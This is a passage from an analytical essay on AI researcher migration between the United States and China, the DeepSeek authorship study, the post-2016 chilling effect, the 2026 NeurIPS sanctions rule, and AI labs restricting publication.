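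A better explanation may be that Shvadron and colleagues include only graduates whom they could match to at least five papers. In an invented example, 15 of 100 graduates move abroad and keep publishing, while 40 of the 85 who stay join companies and publish too little to be included. The data then cover only 60 of the 100, and the leave rate appears to be 25 percent (15/60) instead of 15. The overestimate could be large in AI, because CSET found that around 60 percent of AI PhDs go to work for companies. The government survey probably underestimates the leave rate, since people abroad are harder to sample and less likely to respond. The true rate for foreign graduates is probably between the two estimates.

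The studies found similar destinations for people who left. About half of the 2015 to 2019 graduates who left within five years went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who moved to East or South Asia went to China. China therefore received roughly a fifth of all who left, close to CSET's figure for AI.

Shvadron and colleagues also estimated what the United States loses when a scientist leaves. Patents often cite scientific papers, and companies own most of the patents that do. American owners account for about 70 percent of worldwide patent citations to papers that scientists wrote before leaving, and about 50 percent of citations to papers they wrote afterward. The share held by owners in the scientist's new country rises from about 2 percent to 10 percent.

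So when a scientist leaves, American industry loses some of its use of the scientist's later work, but far from all of it. In the loss formula, *v*, the value lost with each researcher, would be smaller than the researcher's whole contribution. But these citation shares combine all STEM fields, and they leave out teaching and work that never leads to a patent. They also depend on open publication abroad. American companies can cite a former Stanford student's papers from Beijing because the student still publishes them. If the student joins a Chinese lab that keeps its methods secret, the United States could get almost none of the benefit.

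### The researchers behind DeepSeek

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people listed on the first five papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors. They had career records for 271 of them. Of those, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with a US institution at some point. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

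Johnston and Zegart take this last figure as evidence that American institutions "train researchers who leave." The figure can't show that, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese students earn doctorates in the United States, 900 stay and 100 go home, and five of those 100 join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would find five US-trained researchers, all of whom had returned, and might report a return rate of 100 percent when the real rate was 10 percent. Sampling an American lab produces the opposite error. A study of the Chinese graduates who worked on GPT-5, for example, would suggest that almost nobody goes home.

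The same problem also affects Johnston and Zegart's finding that researchers who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay. Only 13 authors had spent five years or more there, and the sample leaves out the many long-term residents who never worked with DeepSeek. Estimating a return rate requires starting with the people who trained in the United States and seeing where they went, as CSET did.

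The 70 percent figure is surprisingly low for contributors to a Chinese company's papers. Some may have been interns or outside collaborators who later went abroad. Others are probably different people with the same names. The career records come from OpenAlex, a free database that groups papers into author profiles. In the first study, these records placed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a cancer center in Texas. They also showed the career of Daya Guo, one of the main contributors to R1, passing through Britain and the United States. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study*, which checked the main contributors by hand, found that Guo earned both degrees at Sun Yat-sen University in China, including a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft's lab in Beijing.

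Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that it often struggled to separate people with the same name. For example, it listed three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people, under "Zhang, Zhiguo." Such errors can credit researchers with foreign affiliations they never had, so the DeepSeek study may understate how homegrown the company's staff are. OpenAlex also split the papers of 87 of the 900 Chinese scholars across more than one profile, which could hide years spent abroad.

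DeepSeek built a leading lab mostly with people who had not trained in the United States, and that finding would hold even if the data contained many errors. Of the 271 authors with records, 191 had no known US affiliation. Even if all 85 authors without records had spent time abroad, about 41 percent of the full list would still have had entirely Chinese careers. But the list includes people who labeled data or worked on the business side, and the core group, the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, looks more international. Only ten of them have purely Chinese records, though Guo's case is a reason to doubt some of the others.

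Restricting entry by refusing student visas would not have kept most of these researchers from DeepSeek, because they never needed one. The study is of little use for judging the effect of open publication, because it lists researchers' affiliations and not what they read. A researcher who has never left China can still have learned the field from papers that American labs published.

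## What happened when US research became less open

Surveys and head counts show where researchers are and what they say they want, but measuring the effect of a closure requires comparing the people it affected with similar people it did not. Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao made this comparison for the worsening of US-China relations after 2016. The evidence from a 2026 NeurIPS sanctions rule and the growing secrecy of American AI companies is less rigorous but more directly about publication.

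### US-China tension after 2016

Hostile talk about China rose sharply during the 2016 presidential campaign. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage. The initiative mostly targeted scientists of Chinese descent. The same year, the State Department shortened visas for Chinese students in sensitive fields. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) treats these events as one shock that began in 2016.

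The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group, here ethnically Chinese students, with the change in a similar unaffected group, here all other students. In an invented example, the share of ethnically Chinese doctoral students who choose a US university falls from 30 to 27 percent, while the share among other students rises from 22 to 22.5 percent. The estimated effect is a fall of 3.5 percentage points, which is the 3-point drop plus the half-point rise that the Chinese students missed. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the shock, as they did before 2016.

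The data come from ORCID, a website where researchers post their career histories. Flynn and colleagues used 129,223 people who started doctorates anywhere in the world between 2008 and 2019, and 50,890 graduates of US universities. They covered 11 fields, from agriculture to computing, and used software to infer ethnicity from names. The table gives the estimated changes for ethnically Chinese students relative to others.

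| Outcome | Average in sample | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a US doctoral program | 23.9% | −3.5 | −15% |
| Entered a program in another English-speaking country | 16.9% | +2.2 | +13% |
| Took first job after a US degree in the US | 85.3% | −3.6 | −4% |
| Took that job in another English-speaking country | 2.6% | +0.8 | +33% |

The comparison accounts for changes that affected all students, but not changes that affected only Chinese students, such as improvements in China's universities. Flynn and colleagues therefore checked whether more ethnically Chinese students were enrolling in China, and found no increase. Most of the missing students seem to have gone to countries like Britain.

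The 15 percent fall is measured against the average for all students. If ethnically Chinese students started from a higher rate, say 30 percent, a drop of 3.5 percentage points would be a fall of about 12 percent for them. Flynn and colleagues also estimate that 5,760 Chinese students stayed away between 2016 and 2019. That looks a little high, since they assume about 6,900 entrants a year before the shock, and 15 percent of that over four years is roughly 4,100.

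The two effects compound. For example, if 100 Chinese students had started US doctorates before 2016, 90 would have stayed in the country at the 90 percent stay rate that CSET found. After the shock, only 85 would start. A 4 percent relative fall would bring the stay rate to 86.4 percent, so about 73 would stay (85 × 0.864). About four-fifths of the loss comes from students who never arrived.

In the loss formula, this puts *d*, the drop in the probability that a researcher comes and stays, at about 17 percentage points. The figure is rough because it combines a stay rate measured years after graduation with a change in first jobs, and applies averages for all of science to one group.

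Those who stayed also published less. Flynn and colleagues matched 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States with 228,139 others who had similar publication records up to 2012. After 2016, the ethnically Chinese group's output fell by 8 to 11 percent relative to the others, depending on the measure, and its members were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. If each of the 73 people in the illustration produced 8 percent less, their combined output would equal that of about 67 people.

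Scientists in China made less use of American research. Flynn and colleagues compared how often papers from China cited US work with how often they cited British work. The US share of references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5 percent of its usual level. The drop was more than twice as large for recent, highly cited papers. American scientists were still publishing, so their papers remained available in China. But scientists there may have heard about fewer of them as fewer people moved between the two countries.

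The decline in openness did China little visible harm. Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American work did not publish significantly less by 2019 than those who had relied on British work. This comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups equally, and paper counts don't measure military or commercial benefits. Still, the finding is some of the best available support for the third premise of the talent argument, that a less open United States loses more than China does.

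### Fear or formal rules?

Flynn and colleagues attribute most of these changes to a "chilling effect", in which people stayed away or withdrew because they expected hostility, even where no rule excluded them. They found no jump in visa denials for Chinese students around 2016, and the declines began before the main policies of 2018. Enrollment also fell among ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China. Researchers with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of them probably born in America, published about 5 percent less.

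Local politics seems to have mattered too. The enrollment decline was concentrated in Republican-leaning states, with no detectable fall in Democratic-leaning ones. Flynn and colleagues obtained application records from one university in each kind of state. Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to other applications at the university in the Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at the one in the Democratic-leaning state. Two universities are a small sample, but application data is useful because students apply before any admissions office or consulate can turn them down.

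The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. Flynn and colleagues note in their appendix that investigations of Chinese scientists were under way well before the China Initiative was named, so some of the early decline could be a response to those investigations. Most students who started in the fall of 2016 had chosen their programs by that spring, months before the election. Campaign speeches might have put some of them off, but a large effect that early would be surprising. The later declines fit the explanation better. By 2018 the relative enrollment rate was five points below its 2015 level.

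The study's results may not carry over directly to AI, because it pools computing with ten other fields, gives no separate estimate for AI, and stops in 2019. The effect on AI could be smaller than average, since Stanford, Berkeley and MIT are all in Democratic-leaning states. It could also be larger, since US enrollment fell 5.7 points instead of 3.5 among ethnically Chinese students from top-ranked universities, who are the most likely to become leading researchers. The productivity results are the hardest to apply to AI, because the data don't distinguish an AI researcher who joins a secretive company from someone who has given up research.

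More recent evidence on AI is limited. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), a computer science professor at a leading American public university complains that it is now very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University, China's two most prestigious. One professor's experience proves little, but it is consistent with the finding about students from top universities. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications, told the same outlet that US-China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019.

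After 2016, the United States partly restricted researchers' entry, often informally. American scientists could still publish freely, so the 17 points don't measure how many researchers a limit on publication would drive away. They do suggest that a government can lose researchers without refusing them visas. A policy that restricts only papers could have a similar effect if Chinese scientists took it to mean they were under suspicion.

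### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

NeurIPS, the conference that supplies MacroPolo's data, became less open in March 2026. The foundation that runs it is based in San Diego and has to follow US sanctions law. In its handbook for the 2026 conference, released on March 23, the foundation said it could not provide "services," including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

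The trouble arose because the handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool covering many more restrictions than the foundation had to enforce, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Read literally, the rule shut out Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and dozens of other Chinese organizations. The Wire China reports that the rule also appeared to bar their collaborators, so a university student who had written a paper with a Huawei engineer could have been excluded.

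Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. On March 25 the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, urged researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, as reported in Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, announced in a *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding travel to the conference and spend the money on other meetings. CAST also said it would no longer accept NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in applications to its programs.

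The same day, the foundation apologized and replaced the link with one to a much narrower list, blaming "miscommunication between the NeurIPS Foundation and our legal team" (NeurIPS, 2026). It said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations and that its policy matched those of other international conferences. The foundation still rejects submissions from organizations on the narrower list.

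CAST did not reverse its own decision. When The Wire China spoke to Chinese researchers in April, one was still unsure whether to submit. Another, who had helped run the review process in earlier years, said many colleagues had decided not to submit for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. This researcher also said CAST and other national bodies had begun asking the organizers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the conferences more competitive.

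The rule lasted four days but did some long-term damage to the conference's standing in China, although Chinese institutions caused part of that damage themselves. The damage is hard to measure because submissions are growing so fast that the total could rise even if many Chinese researchers stayed away. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions for the previous conference, more than twice as many as in 2020.

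This episode is little help in understanding migration, because most of the people it threatened to exclude worked for companies in China and had no evident plans to leave. They could still have posted their papers online, where American researchers would have read them, but they stood to lose peer review, a prestigious line on their résumés and a place at the meeting.

Conferences can influence migration in both directions, because people find jobs there. ByteDance, Ant Group and the video company Kuaishou all recruited at NeurIPS 2025, hoping to attract Chinese researchers back from abroad, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. If Chinese companies and students stopped attending, American labs would meet fewer students from China, and Chinese companies would meet fewer of the researchers they want to bring home.

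### Companies that publish less

American AI companies have provided the most direct test of whether researchers will accept limits on publication. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design, training data and training method out of the technical report it released in March 2023, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which had long published freely, had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer.

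OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had foreseen the change. In a January 2016 email, which the company later released during its dispute with Elon Musk, he wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes." He evidently believed that openness attracted researchers, but that the company could eventually do without it.

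Economists have tried to estimate the dollar value scientists place on the freedom to publish. Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not can mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $120,000 with the right to publish and $130,000 without it, while a weaker one is offered $80,000 with it and $90,000 without it. If the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that doesn't, comparing their salaries suggests that the right to publish comes with $30,000 more in pay, even though each of them was offered $10,000 less for the job that allowed it.

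Stern found this second pattern in real job offers to postdoctoral biologists. Jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out university jobs. The result depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same person, as the example suggests.

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, asked science and engineering PhD students how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that barred them from publishing. Most preferred to publish, but the extra pay they wanted for giving it up varied widely.

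These studies support LeCun's view that publishing matters to scientists, but they also show why a secretive company can still hire them. If a researcher would give up publishing for another $50,000 a year, a rich company can pay that, and the United States doesn't lose the researcher. The company can spend less on such raises by recruiting first among people who care least about publishing.

AI companies can afford far more than that. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, but few people doubt that the sums were very large. Meta was then the most open of the big American labs and let anyone download its Llama models. If top researchers cared most about the freedom to publish, Meta should have had less need to outbid OpenAI, which kept its methods secret.

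The labs also kept hiring from abroad, and Sheehan and Zhuang recorded researchers moving from universities to companies. All of this is fairly good evidence that a well-funded lab can restrict publication without running short of researchers.

The labs' experience is weaker evidence that secrecy has no effect. Pay, computing power and the chance to work on the most advanced models all grew as publication shrank, and any of them could have hidden a loss of researchers due to secrecy. A proper test would compare two labs with similar pay and computers, only one of which stopped publishing, but no such pair exists. The labs' experience is also a poor guide to what would happen if the government restricted publication at universities, which can't pay a new professor millions of dollars. The researchers who care most about publishing are probably concentrated at universities, since the others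 have had good reasons to leave.

The labs' record may also make secrecy look less harmful to recruiting than it is, because until recently their researchers had few alternatives. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 China offered many opportunities to do such work. A Chinese graduate who wanted to build frontier models in 2020 had to accept the American labs' publication rules, but one graduating today can join a Chinese company that works on similar problems and, in DeepSeek's case, publishes papers about how it trained its models.
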